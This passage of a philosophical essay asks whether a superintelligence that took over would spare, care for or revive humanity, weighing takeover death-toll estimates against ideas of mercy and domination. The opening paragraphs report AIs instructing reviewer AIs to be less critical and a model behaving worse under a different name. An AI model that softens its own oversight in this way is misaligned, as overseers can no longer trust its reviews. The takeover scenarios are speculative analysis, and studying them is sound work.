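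Bad habits can also carry over to new tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that launch other AIs to review their work and sometimes give them instructions that make the reviews less critical. It tentatively suggests that the models learned a general tendency to play down problems and applied it to this new task. If so, training does produce dispositions that generalize, but trainers can't always choose which ones.

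It is hard to conclude much from this about a mind that controls a star. The experiments measured what models did, and a model can behave well without caring about anybody. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude behaved worse when the test gave the AI in the story a different name. This suggests that some of Claude's good behavior came from a character it had learned to play, and a superintelligence that had redesigned itself many times might no longer play that character.

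Good results from today's best-behaved models are weaker evidence than they look about what an AI would do after taking over, because most AIs that take over will be ones whose training went badly wrong. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that if developers could make an AI care about people for their own sake, there would be no takeover to worry about. This goes too far, since training might leave an AI with a little concern for people and a much stronger wish for power.

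### Whether concern would last

Oliver Habryka, another participant in the 2023 exchange, thinks that if an AI started out with a little concern for people, that concern would probably not survive the AI's own thinking. Ideas that serve well enough in ordinary life tend to stop making sense when somebody examines them closely and gains unlimited power to act on them. A person from an ancient civilisation might be puzzled that we do nothing for the gods in the sky. We stopped because we found out that the idea did not describe anything, not because we became harsher, and the concern that went with it moved elsewhere or disappeared. Habryka expects that "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference" may all look just as confused to a superintelligence.

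He thinks that he too, after enough reflection, would probably not favor the beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others who could exist instead. An AI with some feeling for human-like minds might prefer to make new ones that it liked better than ours.

Christiano didn't believe that people who thought for a long time would give up 99 percent of their concern for those who already exist. Greenblatt agreed. He said he might accept being replaced if, on reflection, he thought that was best, but he would want to keep alive the people who did not want to die. He also pointed out that many agents will make promises before they finish reflecting and may then be bound by them. Another participant argued that an AI with some kindness would foresee where its reflection was heading and steer away from anything horrifying. Habryka replied that the AI would not find it horrifying. He said that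 people who reason their way to extreme moral views are usually quite comfortable with them, though onlookers are alarmed.

I think Habryka is right that reflection could lead almost anywhere, but that is a reason for uncertainty, not for confidence that everyone would die. If the idea of kindness could change in thousands of ways, some of them leave existing people alive. His argument is stronger when combined with Soares's point about small budgets. If the AI set aside a trillionth of the universe for its slight concern, people would compete for that share with whatever else satisfied the same preference, not with the AI's main projects. Similarly, Arnault has given large sums to help rebuild Notre-Dame, so a stranger who wants $77 from his charitable budget has to be a better cause than the cathedral. If new minds would satisfy the AI's concern better than existing ones, it could spend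 the whole trillionth on them.

Competition between AIs could also gradually remove this concern. If AIs build other AIs, which build others, those that put everything into growth may crowd out those that hold some resources back. But holding back a tiny share would hardly slow an AI's growth. Going from humanity's present 20 terawatts to the output of 10²¹ stars like the Sun takes about 114 doublings. An AI that gave up a trillionth of its growth at each doubling would end up about one part in nine billion smaller than a rival that gave up nothing. Greenblatt adds that an AI with long-term goals could act exactly like its ruthless rivals for as long as it had to and be kind afterwards, so selection would do little to remove its concern for humans.

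A rushed early period is more dangerous, because an AI with only slight concern for humans would not pause for their sake and fall behind its rivals. Its designers might also remove any goal that looked wasteful. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that AIs would reach agreements with each other before their industry made Earth too hot to live on. If they didn't, most people would die before the AIs acted on whatever concern they had.

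### Small preferences that point the other way

The computer engineer Wei Dai worried that an AI with a trillionth part of concern for weak agents might also have a trillionth part of some other human-like preference, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies or exercising power over others. Christiano's reasoning from the number of preferences also applies to these. Dai said that from a purely selfish point of view he might prefer an AI that killed everyone to one that acted on a mixture of such preferences and concern.

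Christiano had not ruled this out. He was arguing against the view that an AI would care so little either way that it would use people for their atoms. But he thinks spite is less likely than kindness, because it is hard to see what an AI would gain from spite during training. Humans evolved among rivals, and a reputation for revenge could protect them. An AI could work out how to threaten someone when it needed to, without being spiteful. Dai suggested that training might still produce spite if developers trained AIs against each other to make them more competitive, or tried to teach them a sense of justice, which could come with a wish to punish.

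Dai's argument weakens the hope that survivors would be glad to be alive more than it weakens the prediction that people would survive. A mind that is cruel or enjoys power needs living people to hurt or rule. The threat to survival is greater if the AI would prefer a different kind of human, as in Greenblatt's example of an AI that makes everyone approve of it. Greenblatt thinks active preferences of this kind are unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the state of the people now alive.

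### Putting numbers on it

Greenblatt estimates the chance that AIs would spare people from the deaths that industrial expansion would otherwise cause. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He then gives a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, be locked in a race, or never get round to it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68 percent, which he rounds to 70.

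He then makes two small corrections. First, he gives perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AIs would care more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on keeping people alive, which lowers the 20 percent to about 15. Second, some AIs might not want to expand quickly. That leaves around a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. He adds two other causes of death.

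| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| A wish to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not kill everyone | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% of people die on average |

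The first three figures for extinction add up to 24 percent. In the other three-quarters of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds another 26 percent of humanity on average, for a total of about half of humanity.

A slight concern for humans would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. While humans can still resist, an AI may gain a lot by killing them, and a willingness to give them a trillionth of its resources won't outweigh that gain. It could also kill fewer people for practical reasons, such as keeping human allies during the transition. Christiano's estimate of a roughly 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill billions includes wars and failures of coordination. He said that accidental killing by indifferent AIs was not most of the reason for his estimate. He can therefore agree with Yudkowsky that a takeover would be extremely dangerous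 while rejecting the usual explanation.

Greenblatt's 85 percent deserves the most suspicion. It covers any motive for sparing people, including payment by someone else, and he does not say how much of it comes from concern for them. A reader who found his reasoning plausible still put the same chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, with only about 1 percent from preferences formed in training and most of the rest from trade with aliens. Replacing the 85 percent with 12.5 percent and keeping the 15 percent chance of failure gives about a nine in ten chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. Two people who agree about nearly everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about this one number, which neither can measure.

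John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, criticised the shape of the estimate in 2026 because he expects either very few people to die or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and they would either stop the AI in time or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. Levin compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board and few of which kill a moderate share. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate as coolly as Greenblatt supposes, since current models tend to defy people when behaving erratically.

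Levin gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves a tiny remnant of humanity in something like a zoo. He gives an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. These figures include outcomes in which no AI takes over. If an AI does take over, he expects about 89 percent of people to die, while Greenblatt expects 50 percent.

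Levin's last figure follows from assuming that every takeover falls in the two deadlier groups and none in the 63 percent. If the middle group kills half of humanity on average, it adds 4 points to the 29, and 33 divided by 37 is 89 percent. But the 63 percent covers takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which Christiano thinks a slightly kind AI might manage. Levin's point about resistance is a good reason to expect fewer half-measures than Greenblatt does. It applies much less to an AI that was strong enough to take control before anyone could resist and had some reason not to hurt people.

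### Reasons to spare people without caring about them

An AI with no concern for humans could still have reasons to preserve them. It might one day meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or for the stored information needed to recreate them, a possibility Yudkowsky himself sometimes mentions. It might suspect that it was living in a simulation whose makers were watching how it treated weaker beings. Or it might want other powerful minds to trust it because it had spared its creators. If an AI saw even a one-in-a-million chance that killing humanity would make it lose everything, giving up a billionth of its resources to avoid that risk would be worthwhile. But it might equally suspect that the watchers preferred ruthlessness, or that it could fake the evidence of having spared humans.

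Trade with humans themselves is a weaker hope. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that gives human welfare no weight. It does not take everything if people can flee to a rival AI, or if it expects to benefit from their work for a long time. It may also pay in advance for goods that people would otherwise not produce. These results depend on people making something useful to the AI. Yudkowsky points out that horses could not save themselves by trading their labour once cars were cheaper than hay. The solar mind could probably get more from the sunlight than people could offer in return for it.

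Advanced minds that preserved humans for payment, insurance or reputation might not need to keep anyone awake. A buyer a billion years from now might be satisfied with eight billion brain scans in cold storage.

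## What mercy is, and what it means to live on another being's terms

Whether an act is merciful depends partly on its motive. A mind that stored eight billion brain scans to sell later would have kept people from being lost completely, but hardly anyone would call it merciful. The answer also depends on whether "mercy" means leniency or compassion.

### Leniency and compassion

The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote *On Clemency* for the emperor Nero, his former pupil, who was about eighteen and had recently come to power. Seneca has Nero reflect that he is the "arbiter of life and death to mankind", able to exterminate tribes and found cities. For a man in that position, mercy means restraint, either not taking revenge when he could or choosing a gentle punishment for someone weaker. Seneca gives several definitions in case one misses something, and they all concern punishment or revenge.

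Seneca's definition of cruelty has the same limit. Cruel people have a reason to punish someone but go too far. Seneca calls people ferocious or mad, rather than cruel, if they kill harmless strangers for the sake of killing. A superintelligence that killed people for the material in their bodies would fit neither description, since it would have no grievance against them and take no pleasure in their deaths.

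Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, meant something broader by mercy. In Question 30 of the second part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he borrows Augustine's definition of *misericordia* as compassion for another's unhappiness that makes us help if we can. He counts people as unhappy when they undergo something they don't want, and he holds that everyone naturally wants to exist and live. The person who receives mercy need not have done anything wrong. Aquinas agrees with Aristotle that we pity people most when they don't deserve their suffering.

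Seneca called pity a disease of the mind, but his wise man still pulls the shipwrecked sailor from the sea, shelters the exile and frees the captive, all with a calm face. The eleventh-century monk Anselm of Canterbury thought God's compassion was similar, in that people experience its effects but God does not experience the feeling. Aquinas likewise allows that mercy can belong to the will, as a displeasure, governed by reason, at someone else's misfortune. So an AI with no emotions could still show compassion in the sense that matters to the people it helps.

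Preserving people would be mercy only if it were done from the right motive. In *Mercy*, Tasioulas (2003) lists reasons states have spared offenders, including bribes, the expense of a trial and labour shortages in distant colonies. He denies that sparing them for these reasons is mercy, because the reasons have little to do with the offender's own interests. By the same reasoning, a mind that preserved people to sell them to aliens would not be showing mercy.

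Aquinas thinks people pity others because they love them, or because they realise that the same thing could happen to themselves. The old and the weak are therefore more merciful, and people who think themselves too happy and powerful to come to harm are less so. He also thinks that supplying what others lack belongs above all to a superior, and that God's power shows itself especially in mercy. The solar mind would then be best placed to show mercy, but it has no rivals and little to fear, so only love could move it to pity.

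### The conflict with justice

Leniency, unlike compassion for the innocent, seems to conflict with justice. In his *Proslogion*, Anselm asks how a perfectly just God can spare the wicked, since justice gives people what they deserve and the wicked deserve punishment. He answers that sparing them is just according to God's own nature, because it is consistent with God's goodness, but not according to what they deserve. *Anselm on divine justice and mercy* (2018) reconstructs this answer sympathetically but concludes that some important questions remain. For example, Anselm thinks it is also just for God to punish the wicked, so it is hard to see why God would spare one sinner and punish another exactly like him.

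In *Mercy* (1968), Alwynne Smart found the same difficulty in criminal sentencing. Suppose a sober driver, keeping to a safe speed, fails to slow down at a crossing and kills a child. Two years in prison would be fair, but the law sets a minimum of ten. If a judge finds a way to impose two years, Smart thinks this is justice, though people call it mercy, because the judge is only correcting the law.

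If ten years is the fair sentence and the judge imposes five out of kindness, another driver who did the same thing and got ten could complain of favouritism. If every such driver gets five years, people will come to see five as the proper sentence, and a kind judge will want to go below that too. Smart follows this process to the point where nobody is punished for anything. She concludes that genuine mercy is justified only when other obligations compel it. For example, a judge might halve a $500 fine because the full amount would be an intolerable burden on the offender's invalid wife and sick children.

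Jeffrie Murphy (1986) argues in *Mercy and Legal Justice* that, on standard theories of retribution, giving criminals less punishment than they deserve is an injustice. In a passage that Tasioulas quotes, Murphy infers that mercy may be a vice that comes from "morally dangerous sentimentality". He finds mercy easier to defend in private disputes. A creditor who forgives a poor man's debt wrongs nobody, because the creditor has a right to the money but no duty to collect it.

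Tasioulas defends mercy in criminal cases too. He treats justice and charity as separate values that can conflict, so a deprived childhood or sincere repentance may be a good reason to punish someone less than he deserves. A sceptic can reply that calling an act unjust already means that, all things considered, one should not do it.

None of this gives a superintelligence a reason to withhold help from humanity, because humanity as a whole has committed no offence against it. A mind that keeps a child alive is not sparing the child a deserved punishment. Smart herself finds it "odd and disturbing" to speak of showing mercy to people who have done nothing wrong. The creditor's kind of mercy does not apply either, because nobody owes the mind their body or their daylight.

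Leniency could matter in a few cases. Some people might fight the mind or try to shut it down, though that wouldn't be wrong if it was seizing power it had no right to. Companies might also have mistreated earlier AIs, if those AIs could be harmed. The mind might then have a real grievance, but only against the people responsible, and most of the world's eight billion people had no say in how anyone treated an AI.

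For everyone else, compassion is the better description. Replying to Smart in *Mercy and Justice* (1969), John Kleinig points out that only a broader idea of mercy makes sense of "mercy killing" or of calling a death a "merciful release". Tasioulas would call a mercy killing charity instead. Ordinary usage will not settle the matter, because people have wildly different intuitions about which acts are merciful, as Markosian observes in *Two Puzzles About Mercy* (2013).

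The solar mind's position is most like that of the conqueror or absolute lord described in Ransome's *Above the Sceptred Sway* (2008), who can grant or refuse mercy as he likes. A captor who could torture or kill a prisoner but chooses not to shows this kind of mercy, even if he had no right to take the prisoner. A mind can have people at its mercy through power alone, without the particular motive that compassion requires.

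### Whether mercy is optional

In *The Merchant of Venice*, Portia tells the moneylender Shylock that he must be merciful. When he asks what compels him, she answers that mercy is not "strained", meaning that nobody can force it. Seneca also says that a person showing mercy decides freely, guided by fairness and goodness rather than by statute. This view makes sense because if people can demand something as their right, whoever gives it to them is only meeting an obligation, and they need not be especially grateful.

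Some philosophers define mercy as something the giver is free to withhold. *Mercy: Its Nature and Moral Status* describes it as a personal response to someone's great need when that person has no effective claim to the response. On Markosian's analysis, a merciful agent chooses the less harmful of two permissible acts out of compassion. So if a superintelligence had a duty to save people, saving them would not be mercy.

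But help can be at someone's discretion either because nobody can make them give it or because they would do nothing wrong by refusing. A prisoner in a locked cellar is at his captor's discretion in the first sense, because nobody else can open the door. Ransome allows that such a captor may well have a moral obligation to treat the prisoner with compassion, and that the prisoner may be entitled to it. Likewise, humans would be at a superintelligence's mercy if it had power over them, whether or not it owed them anything.

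People are most likely to confuse these when the danger comes from the mind itself. If it builds collectors that would block Earth's sunlight, leaving a gap in them is not a gift to humanity, because Earth already had that light.

Mark Murphy defends a much stronger kind of discretion in *God's Own Ethics* (2017), arguing that even a perfect being need not promote the good of its creatures. His argument depends on the difference between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. The taste of a curry gives a diner a reason to order it, but she makes no mistake if she orders something else. Murphy thinks the wellbeing of creatures gives God reasons of this weaker kind, so God could have good reason to help them and still do nothing wrong by not helping.

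Murphy begins his argument for this conclusion by asking why humans have to care about each other. The usual explanations appeal to facts about humans, such as their need to cooperate, their sympathy or their shared nature. These explanations may not apply to a perfect being, which needs nothing from us and is not one of us. Murphy also thinks that whatever is good in creatures is a limited reflection of God's goodness, so God would lack nothing if they did not exist. But he holds that a perfect being would never intend harm to its creatures, either as an end or as a means.

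Murphy shares Anselm's idea of a perfect being, so a critic can use Anselm to answer him. Anselm writes that someone who is good to both the righteous and the wicked is better than someone who is good only to the righteous. By the same reasoning, if two beings had equal power and knowledge and only one helped its creatures, that one would be better, so the other could not be perfect. Murphy can reply that help has no maximum, because God could always make creatures a little happier or create more of them. But the lack of a maximum doesn't excuse giving no help, just as always being able to give away one more dollar doesn't excuse a millionaire who gives nothing.

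Even if Murphy is right about God, a superintelligence would be in a different position, because human life does not get its value from an AI and people were here before it. They may have built it and taught it from their own writings. His rule against intending harm would also protect people poorly, since an AI that boiled the oceans to cool its computers might foresee eight billion deaths without intending any of them. His argument is still useful as a warning that we can't infer from a mind's intelligence alone which of our reasons are also reasons for it.

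### What would count as help

A mind that cares about people, even slightly, still has to decide what would be good for them. In the 2023 exchange, Soares argued that there are many ways to satisfy somebody's preferences and that most of them would go badly for humans. For example, an AI might grant people wishes, and only the most careful people might use theirs in ways that left them alive and well. If the AI met a baby, it would have to decide whether to give the baby what it wanted now or let it grow up and want other things.

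Soares was especially worried about giving people power before they had the wisdom to use it. Teenagers often hold foolish philosophies, and some would commit themselves to one permanently if they could. Adults might do the same more slowly, approving one small change in themselves after another until they reached a result that would have horrified them at the start. To prevent this, the AI might need to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares doubted that many AIs would care about this, even if they cared about human preferences in some looser way.

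Christiano thought this set the standard much too high. He imagined a weaker species, able to speak clearly and about as consistent in its wishes as we are, waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes the humans will let them carry on as before, since the humans gain nothing by killing them and seem to care a little. Another is sure the humans will transform their society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano found the second prediction strange, because ordinary kindness includes respect for autonomy.

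Another participant added that a helper who is afraid of doing damage can leave the others alone. That is good advice for a visitor to a distant planet, but less useful to a mind whose industry is about to make Earth uninhabitable. If that mind wants to keep people alive, it has to intervene and choose how.

Christiano's reply works well for a question as simple as whether people want to die. Soares's worry is more convincing when people cannot easily say no, or when the help changes what they want. A later contributor pointed out that, over thousands of years, humans learned to care for each other well, partly because people who received bad care could push back. Children grow up and complain about their parents, and patients can go to another doctor. Nobody could push back against the solar mind, so it would have to keep listening without being forced to.

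Four imagined arrangements help to test the two views.

A well-kept pet dog has food, medicine and affection, but its owner decides whether it breeds, where it lives and, often, when it dies. Buyers like flat faces, so breeders have given some dogs faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. Owners have the excuse that a dog cannot discuss any of this, but a superintelligence would not have that excuse because it could talk to people.

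A mind that set aside fixed resources for humans would eventually have to restrict births, as owners do when they neuter their pets. Soares described the best outcome he could imagine from a slightly kind AI as small, limited and "ultimately-childless". People might accept a limit on births in return for very long lives, but it would matter greatly whether they had agreed to it or the mind had made them infertile without their consent.

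The mind could set aside a **reserve** where people run their own affairs, which is close to what Christiano's hopeful alien expected. India does something similar by forbidding outsiders to land on North Sentinel Island, whose people drive visitors away with arrows. But a reserve can protect a population while neglecting the individuals in it. Wardens in a wildlife park often let old animals starve, and a mind that wanted only to keep the human species going could let each person die of old age. Greenblatt's shelter would keep people alive on a ruined planet, but most of them would rather keep Earth.

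**Uploading without consent.** A doctor may operate on an unconscious stranger because most people would want to live, but not on a conscious adult who refuses, even if she thinks the refusal is foolish. A mind that scanned everyone's brain by force, destroying their bodies, would be treating eight billion conscious adults and children as if they were unconscious. Soares said most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them.

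Asking the uploads afterwards whether they were glad would not be enough. Someone who believes that an upload is only a copy will expect the copy to be glad and will still think that the original has died. The mind could also have altered the upload to make it approve. Greenblatt counts such alteration as death, so his estimate of survivors excludes anyone the AI has altered in this way.

Asking for consent could also make the rescue take more resources, since many people would refuse to be uploaded, and bodies take more resources to keep alive than uploads do. An AI willing to give up only a trillionth of its resources could offer everyone an upload, but it could not do much for those who refused.

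**Stored brain scans.** A scan that nobody runs has no experiences. By Merkle's criterion the person might not be dead, since the information still exists, but that criterion was meant for patients whose rescuers intended to wake them. People in cryonic storage chose it in the hope of living again, whereas someone an AI scanned by force and kept for a possible buyer made no such choice and may never wake. Soares conceded that saying everyone would die, without mentioning this possibility, might mislead people. He considered adding a footnote about it, but did not think people would find the possibility very comforting.

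Consulting people fixes most of what is wrong in these cases, but it can't settle all of them. Babies can't consent, adults disagree about what an upload is, and an emergency may leave no time to explain. A kind mind might do best to start with changes it could undo. For example, it could shelter someone first and discuss uploading later. If it had already taken the person's body apart, it would have to make a new one to give them a body again.

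### A kind master

Even if the mind consulted everyone and did what they asked, it could stop whenever it liked. The philosopher Philip Pettit would call this domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one agent dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider that person's interests or opinions, even if it never interferes. A slave with a kind master may go years without receiving an order, but he is still a slave, because everything he does depends on his master's continuing goodwill.

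Pettit thinks this dependence does harm even while the master is kind. The slave has to watch his master's moods and may flatter him or hide his complaints. In Pettit's view, free people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Under the solar mind, people might feel they had to stay likeable. They would have no other ruler to flee to, and they might never know whether the mind was listening.

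Seneca's relationship with Nero shows what can happen to people who depend on a ruler's character. *On Clemency* assures the young emperor that his goodness must be real, because nobody can wear a mask for long. It also says that Romans have "all the essentials of liberty except the power of destroying itself". The Romans had no lawful way to stop Nero when he had his mother killed a few years later, or when he ordered Seneca to commit suicide in 65 CE.

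An AI might be far more stable than a Roman emperor. If it could prove that its goals would never change, people would have much less to fear. Some of Pettit's critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, would say people would also be much freer, because they think a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. Pettit would disagree because a slave's freedom still depends on the master's will, however reliably kind the master is. That dependence seems less troubling if the AI is unable to turn against people than if it merely never would, but only the AI may be able to tell which is true.

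Pettit's usual remedy is to give people control over those who have power over them, through laws, courts and elections. The solar mind could do something similar by writing a charter and building a separate mind strong enough to enforce it against its maker. That might need little energy, but the solar mind would have to give up some control over its own future. It might readily spend a billionth of its resources on people and still refuse to let them overrule it even once.

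An obvious objection to putting too much weight on this is that living under a kind master is far better than being dead. A drowning person would not refuse rescue because the lifeguard might have too much power over him, and parents would not let a child die to spare her from growing up under an absolute ruler. Pettit can agree, because he claims that domination is bad, not that it is worse than death. His theory therefore gives a superintelligence no reason to let people die when it could save them as dependants, but it does give the superintelligence a reason to reduce their dependence once they are safe.

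The objection is weaker if the master may not stay kind. There seems to be good reason to save people first and let them decide later, since the living, unlike the dead, can usually change their minds about whether to go on living. But an upload, or a person in a shelter that the mind controlled, might be able to die only while the mind was willing to allow it.

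## The argument that a humane superintelligence would revive the dead

Living people can at least tell a powerful mind what they want from it. The dead can neither ask for help nor refuse it, so their return would depend on what the mind wanted, or on what the living asked it to do. Suppose that the solar mind is humane and has already made all eight billion living people safe. That leaves the few hundred people in cold storage and everyone who died with no such arrangements. The argument that it would go on to revive them can be put in five steps:

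1. A humane superintelligence values each person's life for that person's own sake.
2. Someone who has died has lost something of that value, and reviving them would give it back.
3. The mind can revive them with a tiny share of its resources.
4. Nothing else that the mind cares about weighs more heavily against reviving them.
5. So it would not leave past people dead.

The conclusion follows if the mind also acts on its values, which people often fail to do. Premise 2 assumes that death is a loss to the person who dies, and some philosophers deny this. Premise 3 is plausible for well-preserved patients but much less so for the farmer who died of fever in 1340, because too little evidence of him survives. So even if the other premises are true, the argument covers only a small fraction of the dead, unless a likeness of the person is good enough.

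Premise 1 covers "each person", and the philosopher David Hume thought that including everyone made universal immortality absurd. Tipler (1994), in *The Physics of Immortality*, quotes his complaint that even a porter who is drunk on gin by ten o'clock would have to live for ever, and that new universes would have to be created to hold such people. Anyone who accepts premise 1 has to include the porter. Space would not be a problem, provided that the revived did not keep multiplying. Tipler would leave only the "irretrievably evil" dead. A good person might also hesitate to revive Hitler, but that is no reason to exclude the porter.

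### Love, progress and the family tree

Fedorov, the Russian librarian who called on humanity to resurrect everyone, based his case on family. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)*, he was appalled by the lack of love among living people and by the separation of the living from the dead. He argued that a state can replace a citizen and a team can replace a member, but nobody can replace a parent they love. Remembering the dead does not bring them back, and he thought pride in one's ancestors was only egotism. People who really loved their ancestors would grieve their deaths and work to resurrect them. He believed children owed this to the parents who gave them life. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, stress that for Fedorov resurrection was a collective duty to the dead, and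 more than an object of faith or hope.

If the solar mind consists of humanity's descendants, it has the debt that Fedorov described. A machine that people built and taught from their writings is humanity's child only by analogy, and most of the dead had no part in making it. Owing a debt also doesn't guarantee that the debtor will honor it. Fedorov thought that people might never unite in the common task, in which case God would raise the dead but save only the elect. In the newsletter *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection, revisited* (2025), an admirer tries to link what is owed to what will happen by describing technology as the process of turning what ought to be into what is. But people have also used technology to make nerve gas, so what ought to happen is a poor guide to what engineers will build.

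Yudkowsky's *You Only Live Twice* relies instead on a change in how people value strangers. People once accepted slavery, infant death and dying at thirty as the way things were meant to be, and now they don't. We think a medieval peasant deserved more dignity than he or she would have thought to ask for. Yudkowsky suggests that future people may value our lives more than we dare to, and that they will be sad about anyone who chose to die when they could have been preserved.

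The trend is real but uneven. Yudkowsky points out that the murder of 800,000 people in Rwanda received 1/134 as much media coverage as Michael Jackson's trial. Moreover, the people who benefited from the trend were alive at the time. Nobody has ever been able to revive the long dead, so we have no historical evidence of whether concern for strangers would extend to them. The nearest evidence comes from emergency medicine, where paramedics restart strangers' hearts whether or not anyone would miss them.

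Turchin's *You Only Live Twice* shows how a single revival could lead to all the others. If the mind revived only one woman, she would be lonely, and she would have the same obligation to her parents and other dead relatives as the living had to her. Once they were back, they would want their own dead relatives revived too, and so on until everyone had returned.

This chain would spread quickly. If we go back thirty generations, or about 750 years, each of us has just over a billion places in the family tree. Only around 400 million people were alive then, so many of them must fill several places. Parents who had lost children would extend the chain to people who died young and left no descendants. A cruel father's daughter might not want him back, but his own mother might. Since all humans are related, nearly everyone could return if each person had just one relative who asked for them.

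The chain would stop at anyone who left too little evidence to be reconstructed. A woman revived from a well-preserved brain might ask for a great-great-grandmother who left only a name in a parish register, and the mind could give her only a stranger who fit the record. The chain also makes people's return depend on whether somebody misses them. Tipler expects future minds to revive pets because their owners want them, even if the pets would not qualify in their own right. On Turchin's argument, dead people would be revived for much the same reason. That may be enough to bring them back, but it is a different reason from premise 1, which is that each life matters for that person's own sake.

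### How much "humane" assumes

A humane mind need only care about people roughly as a good person does, and good people disagree about revival. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *You Only Live Twice*, who had signed up with Alcor, found that people he urged to do the same usually said they would not want to come back. Someone could care deeply about everyone alive and still think that the dead need no more help. If a humane mind were instead defined as one that saves every life it easily can, the argument would be circular, because the definition would already include reviving the dead.

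The argument has to persuade that person. A nurse who would restart a stranger's heart a minute after it stopped would also do it an hour later if his brain were intact, and it is hard to see why a century in liquid nitrogen should make his life matter less to her. So ordinary kindness is enough to support reviving a well-preserved patient. She would have better reason to hesitate over the farmer, because she might doubt that the man she was making was the man who had died. That doubt is about whether revival is possible, and it doesn't make her less humane.

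The argument also does not show that a humane superintelligence will ever exist. Someone who is 90 percent sure that such a mind would revive the frozen, but thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that one will exist, would put the chance of a humane mind reviving the frozen at 9 percent.

A mind with only the slight concern that Christiano described might still revive some people. That concern covers only agents who already exist, so it would give the mind no direct reason to help the dead. But billions of living people miss someone who has died, and Turchin's chain could begin with them. If a widow asked for her frozen husband, the mind would have the same kind of reason to wake him as it has to spare her. It might also respect what patients asked for before they died, as courts respect wills. But if it set aside a fixed amount of resources for everything humans wanted, the living might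 prefer to use them to keep Earth's oceans and sky.

### Tipler's argument from cooperation

Tipler tried to show that future minds would be benevolent even if they started out selfish. He expected intelligent life to spread throughout the universe and steer its eventual collapse to extract energy from it. In the last moments, computing power would grow without limit, so minds could think infinitely many thoughts before the end. He called this final state the Omega Point. He regarded a sufficiently exact simulation of a dead person as that person, so he expected the dead to be resurrected once simulating every possible human took an insignificant fraction of the available computing power.

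Tipler treats the question of why the dead would return separately from the question of why they would be allowed to stay. They would return because minds seeking total knowledge would simulate every past that could have led to their present. He compares this to biologists trying to recreate the simplest forms of life that could have arisen on the early Earth. To show that the dead would then receive eternal life, he turns to economics and game theory:

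1. Near the end, minds would have to cooperate to survive, and they could all expect to deal with one another again and again.
2. The political scientist Robert Axelrod found that selfish players who expect to keep meeting do best, on average, by treating each other well and retaliating only against those who have just treated them badly.
3. The most efficient way to follow this strategy is to be kind to everybody whenever kindness costs little.
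4. With so much computing power, keeping the revived dead alive would cost almost nothing.
5. So the minds would keep them alive.

The third step is the weak point, as a standard version of Axelrod's game shows. Two players each earn 3 points a round while they cooperate. A player who cheats earns 5 points once, but then neither trusts the other and both earn 1 point a round. If there is always a 90 percent chance of another round, cooperating earns 30 points on average and cheating earns 14. If the chance is only 20 percent, cooperating earns 3.75 points and cheating earns 5.25. This supports Tipler's claim that selfish players have good reason to cooperate when they expect to meet often.

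But cheating becomes unprofitable only because the victim can retaliate. A revived farmer could do nothing to the mind that was running him, so the mind would earn 5 points in every round, or 50 on average, no matter how many rounds they played. Tipler admits that the revived dead could neither offer anything in return for immortality nor enforce it. His argument therefore requires the minds to extend a habit of cooperation to the powerless, although that habit benefits only players who can hurt each other.

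People sometimes generalise in this way. For example, someone who is polite to colleagues is often polite to waiters. But many eighteenth-century merchants were scrupulous about paying one another while they traded in slaves, and a superintelligence could easily tell its partners from everyone else. Repeated games also do not always end in stable cooperation. In some computer simulations, cooperators take over a population, cheats multiply by exploiting them, and the cycle starts again.

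Tipler adds that we can probably count on kindness because doing good would take hardly more resources than doing evil, especially if whoever decides is "basically good". This relies again on the first premise of the argument for revival, a premise that game theory was supposed to make unnecessary. He also borrows the economist Gary Becker's definition of an altruist as someone who is made happier simply by another's happiness. Tipler calls this love, and claims to have shown rigorously that if we receive immortality, it will be because the Omega Point loves us. This does not follow, since a mind could keep people alive for ever in order to study them.

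### What the critics rejected

Most of the criticism of Tipler concerned his physics. The philosopher Graham Oppy noted in *Colonising the Galaxies*, written around 1999, that the consensus favoured a universe that expands for ever, which would rule out Tipler's theory. Later evidence that the expansion is speeding up counts further against it. Oppy also denies that a computer simulation of a person could be a person, because it only represents flesh and blood. He doubts that even a robot that functioned just like him would be him, because it would have no causal connection with him and there could be many such robots.

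None of this shows whether a mind that could revive people would want to. On that question Oppy says only that it is hard to see why the owners of such computers would try to emulate people who had actually lived. This is a fair challenge to Tipler, who claims to know that they would, but it doesn't show that a humane owner would have no reason to revive people. In *Re: The Physics of Immortality*, a mailing-list message, Sandberg (1998) called the prediction of benevolence the weak part of the theory, though he did not think the argument was all that bad.

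In a 1995 review for the London Review of Books, the philosopher John Leslie notes that Tipler gives different motives in different places, and lists three of them. Future beings might need detailed simulations of the past to control the collapsing universe, they might enjoy learning about the past, or they might want to make up for the miseries of our present lives.

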